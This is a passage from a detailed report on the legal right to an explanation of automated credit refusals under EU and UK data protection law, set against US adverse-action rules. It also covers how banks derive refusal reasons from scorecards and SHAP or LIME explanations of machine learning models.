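Richard de la Tour wanted people to be able to verify a consistent causal link between the method and the result, but the Court did not include this test in its ruling. An applicant therefore has a right to a true explanation but limited means of proving that an explanation is false. A contradiction between two documents, as in CK's case, is good evidence. Without one, the applicant may need help from the supervisory authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the company. If the company claims that a trade secret or another person's data are at stake, the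 authority or a court decides what the applicant may see.

### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Before the ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, predicted that the regulation would "effectively create" one, allowing users to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They saw this as a large challenge for industry and an opportunity for computer scientists to design explainable systems.

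*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) took the opposite view. It distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. A lender can say before a decision that its system uses certain types of data to produce a credit score. It normally has to wait until after the decision to say what score a person received, which of their data the system used and how much weight each item had.

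In their view, the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind, which they called a "right to be informed". They had several arguments:

- The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, which is not binding, and not in Article 22(3), which is.
- An earlier draft of the regulation had contained such a right, and the legislators seem to have left it out on purpose.
- Articles 13 and 14 require information before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 repeats their wording.

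Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that both sides had paid too little attention to Articles 13 to 15. They argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to an explanation, even if it isn't called one. They proposed judging an explanation by what it enables the person to do. For example, it should let someone understand a decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim. They thought it was a mistake to draw a strict division between explaining the system and explaining the decision.

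The CJEU's ruling is closest to Selbst and Powles's position. The Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h), defined it by its purpose and included the result of the individual decision in it. It used recital 71 to interpret the article, without having to treat the recital as binding. The ruling answers the argument from Article 22(3) well, since the right does not need to appear there if Article 15 already contains it. It answers the argument from the drafting history less completely, as the Court did not discuss it.

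However, Wachter and colleagues were right about some of the limits. They warned that any right to an explanation would cover only a narrow range of solely automated decisions with significant effects, and the ruling concerns only those decisions. It also does not give anyone a general right to inspect an algorithm.

A legal treatise, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that the EU right "now has content". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided between a limited right to be informed and a full right to explanation. Under current EU law, a right merely to be informed is hard to reconcile with the Court's words "genuine right to an explanation". The remaining disagreement is about details, including how far the bank must disclose weights and when a counterfactual is enough.

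The same work suggests using the GDPR to interpret the Consumer Credit Directive's explanation requirement, because the wording is similar, though it notes that not everyone accepts this. If courts agree, an EU bank will have to meet the standard set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in many cases where an underwriter made the final decision.

### How much the ruling counts in the UK

The ruling binds the Vienna court and, according to the CJEU's press release, other courts in EU member states that face a similar issue. Applicants in the UK can also cite it, as they can SCHUFA Holding. Under section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, UK courts may take both rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

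The argument is fairly strong. The UK GDPR began as a copy of the EU regulation, which the 2018 Act retained in UK law, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. Both versions still use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The purpose is also similar, because Article 22C of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lets people make representations about an automated decision and contest it. A few months after the CJEU's ruling, Parliament passed an Act that amended Article 15(1)(h) and left that phrase unchanged, although it may not have considered the matter.

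A UK bank could reply that the CJEU relied partly on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is no longer part of UK law. It could also argue that Article 15 need only cover the system in general, because Article 22C(2)(a) now separately requires information about the individual decision. The second argument would not help the bank much in practice, because the bank would have to admit that it owed the applicant an individual explanation under Article 22C.

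The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 is closer to the bank's reading of Article 15. It says that the right of access covers the same details about automated decisions as the privacy notice. When replying to a request, the bank "must" say that it makes such decisions and give meaningful information about the logic and the envisaged consequences. The guidance says only that the bank "should" include information about automated decisions it has already made about the requester. In the EU, the right of access includes an explanation of the particular result.

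The draft also recommends giving people secure remote access to their data where possible. It suggests describing the types of information the automated system uses, why they are relevant or how they influence the decision, how the system processes them, and the likely impact.

Article 15(1A) of the UK GDPR also limits people's entitlement to what the controller can provide after a "reasonable and proportionate" search. This could excuse a bank from searching through years of old emails for any mention of the applicant, but it should rarely excuse the bank from finding the score, scorecard and cut-off behind a recent refusal, which are ordinary business records.

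To avoid an argument about which article applies, a UK applicant should use one letter to ask for the data and the logic under Article 15 and an explanation of the individual decision under Article 22C.

### Time limits for the reply

Under the EU GDPR, a controller must answer an access request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. It can add two months if the complexity and number of requests require it, as the law firm Fieldfisher summarises.

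The UK time limits are similar, but the rules for calculating them are now more detailed. Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Data protection and privacy*, added these rules to the UK GDPR as Article 12A. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, reports that the Act's changes to access requests came into force on 5 February 2026.

| Question | UK rule |
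|---|---|
| When does the month begin? | When the bank has received the request, any proof of identity it needed and any fee it was allowed to charge, whichever comes last |
| Can the bank take longer? | Yes, by two further months, if the complexity or number of the person's requests makes this necessary |
| What must it do to extend the period? | Tell the applicant within the first month and give reasons |
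| Can it pause the period? | Yes, while it waits for details that it reasonably needs to identify the information or processing the request is about |

The ICO's *What should we consider when responding to a request?* (2025) gives examples of how to calculate the deadline. An organisation that receives a request on 1 January must respond by the end of 1 February. With an extension, the response to a request received on 7 August is due by 7 November. If the deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, it moves to the next working day.

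If a bank receives a request on 14 May, asks for clarification on 15 May and gets the answer on 18 May, the time limit pauses for four days and the deadline moves from 14 June to 18 June. The ICO says organisations should not routinely ask for clarification and cannot force someone to narrow a request. Even so, an applicant who has banked with the lender for twenty years can avoid a delay by giving the date of the application and saying that the request is about its refusal.

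Complexity can at most give a bank more time to answer a request. A bank might claim that a machine learning score makes the request complex, and the ICO does say that specialist work to make information intelligible can add to complexity. But it also says that needing legal advice is unlikely to count if the organisation routinely obtains such advice. By the same reasoning, a bank that refuses people by algorithm every day should have an explanation ready.

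The ICO's *A guide to subject access* says that people can make the request orally, in writing or through social media, and that the organisation usually cannot charge for answering. A written request is still better because it proves the date.

### What a reply should contain

The list below assumes that the refusal was solely automated and that the request is for the data and the logic behind it.

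| Content of the reply | EU GDPR | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the bank makes solely automated decisions | Required | Required |
| The applicant's data, including the score or profile actually used | Required | Required, subject to a reasonable and proportionate search |
| Any available information on where the bank got data that the applicant did not supply | Required | Required, subject to the same limit |
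| Meaningful information about the logic, in plain language | Required | Required |
| The procedure and principles actually applied to this applicant | Required | Recommended by the ICO in an access reply; Article 22C separately requires information about the decision |
| The significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | Required | Required |
| An explanation of why the score used differs from one the company gave the applicant | Required | Unsettled, but the EU ruling is a persuasive argument for it |
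| A statement of how far different data would have changed the result | Sufficient in some cases | Possibly sufficient in some cases, if a UK court follows the EU ruling |
| The exact points or weight for each factor | Not expressly required, though a court may find that the explanation is inadequate without them | Not expressly required |
| The full formula or algorithm | Not required, and not sufficient alone | Not required; the ICO advises against overly technical explanations |
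| A detailed description of every step | Not required, and not sufficient alone | Not required |
| Other applicants' scores for comparison | Not required as a matter of course | Not required as a matter of course |

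## What the lender or agency may hold back

A bank or credit reference agency may keep some details of its scoring secret, but it cannot use trade secrets as a reason to explain nothing. Companies usually give one of three reasons for withholding information: the scoring model is a trade secret, the answer would reveal other people's data, or applicants would use the details to manipulate their scores or commit fraud. In the EU, when a company relies on trade secrets or other people's data, a supervisory authority or court, not the company, decides what the applicant may see.

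### When a scorecard is a trade secret

Directive (EU) 2016/943 protects information as a trade secret only if it meets three conditions:

- It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

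A scorecard's table of points can meet all three conditions. The first also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components, so the table can be secret even though every lender knows that missed payments lower a score. That general fact is not secret, so a bank cannot cite secrecy as a reason for not telling an applicant that a missed payment counted against them.

A company also cannot claim secrecy for what it has published, which limits what SCHUFA can withhold about its new twelve-criteria score. According to Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the agency has been introducing the score since spring 2026 and promotes it as transparent.

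The points may be worth less commercially than lenders suggest. A competitor could copy the table, but a model fitted to one bank's customers predicts less well for another's. Similarly, the regional court in Bayreuth thought that SCHUFA's market position probably depended less on its software than on the many companies that regularly send it data (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025).

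### Who decides under the EU GDPR

Dun & Bradstreet Austria cited a trade secret when it refused to tell CK more about her score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, paragraphs 67 to 76), the CJEU held that a controller that believes the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the "allegedly protected information" to the competent supervisory authority or court. The authority or court then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see.

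The Court started from recital 63 of the EU GDPR, under which access should not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets and software copyright, but protecting those rights should not result in "a refusal to provide all information". The Court took the procedure from an earlier case, *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, which allowed a national court to inspect personal data before deciding whether the other party could have them. The national court can order full or partial disclosure. A bank that proves its scorecard is a trade secret may therefore still have to disclose information about it, because the applicant's interest may outweigh the bank's.

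The CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case balancing in advance. The EU GDPR therefore precludes a provision such as paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, which excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party.

Giving the scorecard to an authority does not make it public. Article 54(2) of the EU GDPR binds the authority's members and staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave. But the applicant cannot comment on a document they have not seen. The Vienna court raised this problem when it referred the case, as Richard de la Tour reports in his Opinion.

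The ruling also leaves unclear when a bank must involve the authority or a court. Read literally, it obliges the bank to contact the authority as soon as it withholds something. But authorities could hardly examine a scorecard after every access request, and a court has no role until someone brings a case. An applicant should therefore assume that nobody will check the bank's claim unless the applicant complains.

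### An example: the points on a scorecard

Suppose the applicant who scored 570 against a cut-off of 593 asks an EU bank for the whole table of points, and the bank replies that it is a trade secret. The dispute could then proceed as follows:

1. The bank explains everything that is not in dispute, and says what it is withholding and why. In CK's case, the Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency should at the very least have given sufficient reasons for not providing the information.
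2. The applicant complains, and the bank gives the table to the authority or court.
3. The authority checks whether the table meets the three conditions for a trade secret.
4. It considers whether the applicant needs the points to understand and contest the refusal. They probably do not if the bank has shown that a missed payment in March made the difference. They may do if the bank's explanation does not account for the score.
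5. It orders full, partial or no disclosure. A partial order might cover the points this applicant received but not those for answers they did not give.

Even if the authority lets the bank withhold the whole table, the bank can explain a good deal:

| What the bank withholds | What it can still explain |
|---|---|
| The points for each answer | Which facts lowered the score, starting with the most important |
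| The exact intervals, such as two to five years at an address | That the applicant's short time at their address counted against them |
| The formula | That the system adds points for payment history, debts and other named factors |
| The cut-off | That the applicant would have passed without the missed payment |

Richard de la Tour thought a proper explanation would seldom reveal a trade secret, because Article 15(1)(h) does not require technical details that a layperson could not follow. His argument is convincing for a complex algorithm but less so for a short scorecard, where the points are easy to understand and are also the part a competitor would most like to copy.

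### How courts have weighed secrecy since 2025

LG Bayreuth did the balancing two months after the CJEU's ruling. The claimant had asked SCHUFA for its calculation method and the weight of each criterion. The court let SCHUFA keep its formula secret but ordered it to state, for each item of data, what her score would have been without that item. If several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to group them and give the score without the whole group. Without this grouping, the answer could be misleading. For example, if a system treats three missed payments the same as one, removing any one of the three changes nothing.

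The court reasoned that a formula would not help the claimant but could help third parties interested in SCHUFA's secrets. It thought that seeing what her score would be without each item would help her avoid behaviour that counted against her, and it did not see how outsiders could use those scores to rebuild the system. SCHUFA had itself announced that it would give comparable information in future.

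This solution reveals more than the court suggested if the score comes from a simple scorecard. If an applicant scored 570 and would have scored 601 without a missed payment, the missed payment lowered their score by 31 points. They can work out the effect of every other item in the same way, and a few thousand applicants who pooled their answers could reconstruct much of the scorecard. That risk is a reason to examine the particular model before deciding. LG Bayreuth heard the claimant but took no other evidence, so it did not carry out the inspection of the formula that the CJEU's procedure envisages. SCHUFA had given it little reason to do so, because it made only a blanket reference to trade secrets.

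Other German courts have given secrecy more weight. In *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025), LG Nürnberg-Fürth, the first court to hear the Nuremberg case, held that SCHUFA could withhold weights, calculation steps and anything else that would allow a comparison calculation. It would have reached the same result even if the score had been an automated decision. But it ruled in January 2025, six weeks before the CJEU. In April, LG München II still accepted that a controller could invoke trade secrecy for its algorithm. That decision is easier to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, which does not require disclosure of the full algorithm.

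The Wiesbaden court went further towards disclosure in November 2025, finding that SCHUFA should have explained the specific factors behind the consumer's score and how they were weighted, PPC Land reports. The state's data protection commissioner must take action against SCHUFA but may choose how, according to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

### What remains of Germany's 2014 ruling

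For years, German agencies relied on a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) of 28 January 2014. The BGH held that an agency must disclose the personal data it holds but can keep its scoring formula secret, including how it weights different factors and how it makes up the reference groups with which it compares people. According to the law firm Hunton, the dispute was about these two elements. The claimant's car finance had at first fallen through because SCHUFA supplied incorrect information, according to a background note from the state data protection commissioner (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg, 2014).

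Article 15 of the EU GDPR keeps the duty to disclose the data, and the complete formula is still largely protected. But the BGH decided the case under pre-GDPR law, and its judgment can no longer support a general rule that weights are always secret. The CJEU rejected Austria's provision because it fixed the outcome in advance, and a judge-made rule would have the same defect.

The BGH ruled again on SCHUFA's scores on 21 October 2026, in four cases from Dresden. Dresden's higher regional court had required SCHUFA to disclose its weighting almost regardless of the circumstances, according to Hubrig. The BGH overturned those judgments and held that people can demand a fuller explanation of the calculation and weighting only if a score had noticeable consequences for a contract. But it also made such consequences easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a score and the company refused the contract shortly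 afterwards, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the Dresden court must rehear all four cases.

Hubrig objects that the BGH has turned the right of access into merely a way to limit damage after the event. Someone already refused a credit card loses little by this and gains from the presumption. But the presumption helps only if the agency sent a score, and SCHUFA denied sending one in the Nuremberg case.

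### Other people's data

The expert in CK's case had wanted the agency to disclose other people's profiles. Richard de la Tour thought Article 15(1)(h) should not normally require this, but suggested that anonymised examples could help CK understand the decision. If a check requires real profiles, the authority or court can inspect them itself.

A credit card applicant is more likely to encounter the problem through a financial association. Suppose a bank refuses someone partly because their former partner went bankrupt. A full explanation would reveal the bankruptcy, but if the bank says nothing, the applicant cannot challenge a link that should have ended with the relationship. The bank could identify the link and say that it relied on the linked person's record, without describing that record. The applicant would then know what to dispute, although they might guess what the record contains.

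Protecting other people's data does not justify hiding which company reported a missed payment, because the GDPR protects data about individuals, and a bank or phone company is not an individual.

### Whether applicants would game the score

SCHUFA has argued that disclosing its formula would encourage manipulation and fraud. The argument is weak for factors that applicants can improve only by becoming a better credit risk, and stronger for those they can improve without changing their finances.

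| Factor | What an applicant could do | Risk of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Pay on time from now on; they cannot remove a correct entry | Low, since paying on time is what the lender wants |
| Court judgments and insolvencies | Pay what they owe and wait | Low |
| Card balances | Repay debt, or move it temporarily to a lender that does not report to the agency | Moderate |
| Recent credit applications | Wait before applying again | Moderate, since waiting does not improve their finances |
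| Income, job and time at address | Lie on the form | High, unless the bank verifies the answers |
| Fraud checks, such as several applications from one device | Use another device | High, since a fraudster can avoid the check at little cost |

Exact thresholds are the most useful information for someone who wants to cheat. An applicant who knows that two years at an address earns 15 extra points may report 20 months as two years. This risk justifies withholding the threshold, but not the fact that a short time at the address lowered the score. A bank can also verify how long the applicant has lived there, which protects it from people who lie without knowing the threshold.

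The CJEU's ruling does not treat the risk that applicants will game their scores as a separate ground for secrecy. An EU bank worried about this would still have to show that the details are a trade secret, or rely on a national law that restricts access for a purpose Article 23 of the EU GDPR permits, such as preventing crime.

### The UK position

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains no general exemption for trade secrets. A bank that wants to protect its scorecard would rely on Article 15(4) of the UK GDPR, under which the right to a copy of one's data must not adversely affect others. Article 15(4) does not mention the separate right to an explanation of the logic. Recital 63 covers access more broadly and names trade secrets, but it is only an aid to interpretation and also states that the result should not be a refusal of all information. A UK bank therefore has a reasonable case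 for withholding its full table of points, but a poor one for withholding the main reasons for a refusal.

Schedule 2 to the Act contains two exemptions that matter more directly for the other grounds:

- **Crime (paragraph 2).** The bank can withhold information to the extent that disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. This can protect a fraud check, but rarely the effect of a missed payment. Section 157(2A) of the Consumer Credit Act has a similar exception for naming the agency.
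- **Other people's data (paragraph 16).** The bank need not disclose information that identifies another individual, unless that person consents or disclosure without their consent is reasonable. A former partner's bankruptcy would raise this question.

Both exemptions apply only as far as necessary, so the bank must still disclose the rest.

The duty the CJEU imposed to hand disputed information to an authority or court does not bind UK banks. If a UK case reaches court, section 180A of the Data Protection Act 2018, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lets the court inspect the disputed information. The court cannot order the bank to show the information to the applicant before deciding that the applicant is entitled to it.

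## Working out the reasons and writing them so that applicants understand

To explain a refusal, a bank must first establish which facts caused it, and reasonable methods can give different answers. This happens even with a simple scorecard, where anyone can check the arithmetic. Machine learning models are harder to explain, because the bank usually needs separate software to estimate which facts led to the refusal.

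### An invented scorecard

In a fictional example, a bank's scorecard starts every applicant at 400 points, adds points for six facts, and refuses anyone who scores below 620. One applicant gets 180 points for the six facts, for a total of 580, 40 short of the cut-off.

The bank ranks the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each fact with a benchmark. The table uses two benchmarks, the maximum points for that fact and the average points for applicants who only just passed.

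| Fact | Applicant's points | Maximum | Below the maximum by | Average for those who just passed | Below that average by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 80 | 35 | 75 | 30 |
| Share of card limits used | 15 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Time at address | 15 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Recent credit searches | 25 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Electoral roll | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 above |
| Age of bank account | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 above |

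If the applicant's points are compared with the maximum, the main reason for the refusal is high use of card limits, which lost them 55 points, followed by missed payments (35), time at address (25) and searches (15). If they are compared with the points of people who narrowly passed, the main reason is missed payments (30), followed by card use (25), time at address (15) and searches (5).

The top reason changes because many people who narrowly passed also used a lot of their card limits. They scored an average of only 40 out of 70 for card use, compared with 75 out of 80 for missed payments. A missed payment therefore distinguishes the applicant from people who got the card more than heavy card use does.

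Both rankings are reasonable. Distance from the maximum shows where the applicant has most to gain, although it favours facts that carry many points. Most people who ask why they were refused want something closer to the second ranking, distance from the average, which shows how they differ from people the bank accepted. But that average moves when the bank changes its cut-off or attracts different applicants, so the same record could produce a different main reason a year later.

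Both methods rank card use and missed payments as the top two reasons, but in opposite order. If the bank gives the applicant only one reason, the reason it gives depends on the method it chose. In this case, the bank can avoid most of the problem by giving at least two reasons.

### What would have changed the result

An applicant cannot tell from a ranking of reasons whether fixing the top one would have been enough. To find out, the bank has to recalculate the score with the facts changed.

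| Change to the applicant's data | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Card use in the lowest band (70 points) | 635 | Approval |
| Card use in the middle band (45 points) | 610 | Refusal |
| Deletion of a wrongly recorded missed payment (80 points) | 615 | Refusal |
| That deletion, and card use in the middle band | 645 | Approval |
| Maximum points for both time at address and searches | 620 | Approval |

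Missed payments are the top reason in one of the rankings, but deleting the incorrect entry would have left the applicant five points short of getting the card. The correction is still worth making, because an improvement in any of the other three weak facts could then make up the difference.

The last row shows why it matters which counterfactual the bank mentions. The applicant could have reached exactly 620 without repaying any debt, by staying at the same address and not applying for credit for long enough. That is as true as the first row, but an applicant told only about waiting would not learn that their card use was the bigger problem, or that their file contained a mistake.

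With a scorecard this small, the bank can test every change to one or two facts. If each fact has three bands, there are 12 possible single changes and 60 possible pairs, and a computer can score them all immediately. The bank can then discard changes that nobody could make and report the smallest remaining change that would have reversed the refusal. It should also report the effect of correcting any entry that the applicant disputes, even if the correction would not have changed the result.

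Researchers call the second kind of statement a semi-factual. It describes a change that would have made no difference. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gives the example of a rejected borrower who learns that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. A longer version adds "because your Age is 57". According to the study's subtitle, people prefer the longer kind. The invented applicant could similarly be told that the bank would have refused them even without the missed payment, because of their high card use.

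A counterfactual describes a past decision and does not guarantee approval next time. The applicant who moves into the lowest band of card use passes by only 15 points, and the hard search from the refused application could reduce that margin. The bank may also have changed its scorecard by the time the applicant reapplies.

### When a policy rule caused the refusal

Suppose the same bank also refuses anyone who applied for the same card in the previous 30 days, and this applicant applied 21 days ago. The tables still describe the scorecard correctly, but the bank would have refused even an applicant with the maximum of 710 points, so it would be false to give card use or missed payments as the reason. The applicant might spend months repaying their cards when they needed to wait nine days.

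In this version of the example, though, the score is also below the cut-off, so waiting nine days would not get them the card either. The bank can find the reasons by running the application twice more, once with the policy rule switched off and once with a passing score. If either change alone leads to approval, the rule or score that the bank changed is the reason. If neither does, the bank has to give both reasons and say that each would have led to refusal on its own.

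For the same reason, every "approval" in the table of counterfactuals assumes that the applicant would have passed every other check. A bank that has not checked affordability can say only that the applicant would have passed the credit-score check.

### How US lenders have to choose reasons

The United States is a useful comparison because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover the choice of reasons in some detail. According to the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, consumers benefit from learning, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job, and not just that they failed to meet a lender's standards.

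Regulation B, as published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender's statement of reasons to be specific and indicate "the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough, so the sample reason on first direct's website would be insufficient in the US.

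A US lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It can either include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. The duty applies whether software or a person made the decision, so a US applicant refused by a human underwriter can get the main reasons, which UK law does not guarantee.

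The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways of picking reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the facts on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, as in the second ranking above, or it can make the same comparison with the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce "substantially similar" results.

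Distance from the maximum is not one of the two methods named in the commentary. In the invented example, it gives the same four facts in a different order, so a US lender that listed all four would probably comply. A lender that gave only the top reason would have a weaker case, because that reason would be card use, whereas under the commentary's first method it would be missed payments. The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but it describes more than four as unlikely to help.

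It also deals with refusals that do not come from the score alone:

- If an automatic rule caused the refusal, such as one on bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that specific factor.
- If the applicant passed the score but an underwriter then refused them, the reasons must come from the underwriter's assessment.
- If the score fell in a grey area and an underwriter then refused, the reasons must come from both stages.

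The US standard is low in one respect, because the lender need not explain how or why a fact counted against the applicant. It can give the reason as "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. An EU bank could not rely on such a label after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the applicant must be able to understand how the system used their data.

The commentary also says that disclosing the key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score does not satisfy the duty to explain a refusal. A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if the number of recent searches is one of them. UK and EU banks also risk confusing the reasons for a score with the reasons for a refusal when an agency sends reasons with its score. Those reasons explain the agency's score, which may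 have been a small part of the bank's own scorecard.

Recent changes have left these duties in place. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes, and none concerns statements of reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) had warned lenders that ticking a reason on a sample form was adequate only if the reason was specific and was a principal one. The CFPB has since withdrawn this circular, along with a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025. But the regulation and its commentary still contain the basic requirement, so a US lender cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse.

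Individual US states can add their own requirements. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes.

### Getting reasons out of a machine learning model

On a scorecard, each fact about the applicant has its own points, so the bank can find the reasons for a refusal by looking up the points. In many machine learning models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so the bank has no fixed points to look up.

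Suppose a missed payment alone would lower an applicant's score by 20 points compared with an accepted applicant's, and heavy card use alone would do the same, but both together lower it by 70. If the bank adds the missed payment first, the missed payment accounts for 20 points and card use for the other 50. If the bank adds card use first, the figures are reversed. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is each fact's average share over all possible orders. Here it is 35 points for each fact, and the two values add up to the full 70.

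In general, the calculation starts from a reference applicant and replaces that person's data with the refused applicant's, one fact at a time. Let v(S) be the model's score when the facts in the set S have the refused applicant's values and all other facts have the reference values. For a model with n facts, the Shapley value of fact i is the following sum over every set S that does not contain i:

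Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. The second bracket is the change in the score when fact i is added to the facts in S.

On an additive scorecard the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the differences in points. Compared with the average of applicants who narrowly passed, the invented applicant loses 30, 25, 15 and 5 points on the four weak facts and gains 10 and 20 on the two strong ones. The net loss of 45 is the gap between their score of 580 and the group's average of 625. The second ranking method therefore already calculates Shapley values.

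For complex models, the number of scores needed doubles with every additional fact. Six facts require 64 scores for each reference applicant, and 30 would require more than a billion. Banks can reduce this number by grouping related facts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method by Nair and colleagues that combines, for example, several measures of credit history into one factor that a lender can explain to an applicant. The method then divides the gap between the applicant and an approved profile among these factors and reports the largest.

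Otherwise, software has to take shortcuts. The best-known family of tools is SHAP, which includes TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees, while KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample. Another tool, LIME, fits a straight-line model to the complex model's results for cases similar to the applicant's and takes the reasons from the simpler model.

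A SHAP result needs translating into plain language before an applicant can use it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, shows a SHAP chart for a declined application. The chart starts at 0.7, the average model output for "good credit", and coloured bars move it down to 0.32. The bars show which facts lowered the result, but only relative to an average applicant, and a layperson would have little idea what 0.32 means.

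### How stable the reasons are

The main reason given for a refusal can depend heavily on the choice of reference applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five datasets. They calculated exact Shapley values for six groups of facts, first against a random selection of applicants who had narrowly passed, and then against those whom the model treated as most similar to the refused person. Switching references changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%.

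One case, chosen because the change was unusually large, involved an applicant who had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of their card limits. When the applicant was compared with the random group, arrears were the main reason, because barely half of that group had any arrears and its average card use was also 53%. When the applicant was compared with the similar group, card use became the main reason, because everyone in that group had arrears and average card use was 27%. The applicant's record and the model were the same in both comparisons.

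The invented scorecard had the same problem. Better software will not solve it, because each answer is correct for its own comparison group. A bank should choose the group in advance, write down why, and use it for every applicant. Otherwise it could choose, case by case, whichever group gave the least awkward reason.

The tools themselves also introduce variation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a neural network rejected a loan application from a German dataset with high confidence. One run of SHAP highlighted the credit amount and existing credit lines, among other facts. A second run, on the same model and applicant, highlighted savings, current account status and credit history. An applicant who received both explanations could reasonably suspect the bank of making up its reasons.

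In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did.

A bank could make its software repeat the same random choices so that every run gave the same answer, but that would hide the variation without showing which answer was right. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that a common technique, summarising the comparison data, made the runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full data. Where a bank can group its facts into a handful of factors, it is better to calculate the values exactly, as Sudjianto and Burakov did, because that removes the sampling variation.

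A bank can probably be more confident about the first reason in its notice than about the third or fourth. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared how variables ranked across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The most and least important variables kept fairly stable positions, while the positions of those in the middle varied.

Different methods also disagree with each other, though not always badly:

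| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) | SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model | They shared 8 of their top 10 facts, but LIME's first was SHAP's eleventh |
| *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) | Two methods based on Shapley values | They agreed on which facts had priority in 87.7% of cases |
| *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) | Models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 pairs across 24 datasets | Tree-based and linear models gave systematically different reasons |

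The first result concerns rankings for the model as a whole, so it does not show how often an individual applicant would get a different main reason. In the last result, each explanation may be accurate for its own model, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. This is a problem mainly for a bank that refuses people with a complex model and explains the refusals with a simpler one, since the simpler model's reasons may differ from the complex model's even when their decisions match.

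*XALIGN* (2026) proposes treating agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. On German credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for the loan's length and amount and the state of the applicant's current account. Comparing methods is a sensible check before a bank sends out a reason, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than agreement with LIME.

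An exact explanation can still sound absurd if the model has learned an odd pattern. Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that a long credit history could count against people with high card use. For the applicant above, a history of more than 24 years was an adverse factor in the comparison with the random group. A bank that gets such a result should investigate the model before writing the letter.

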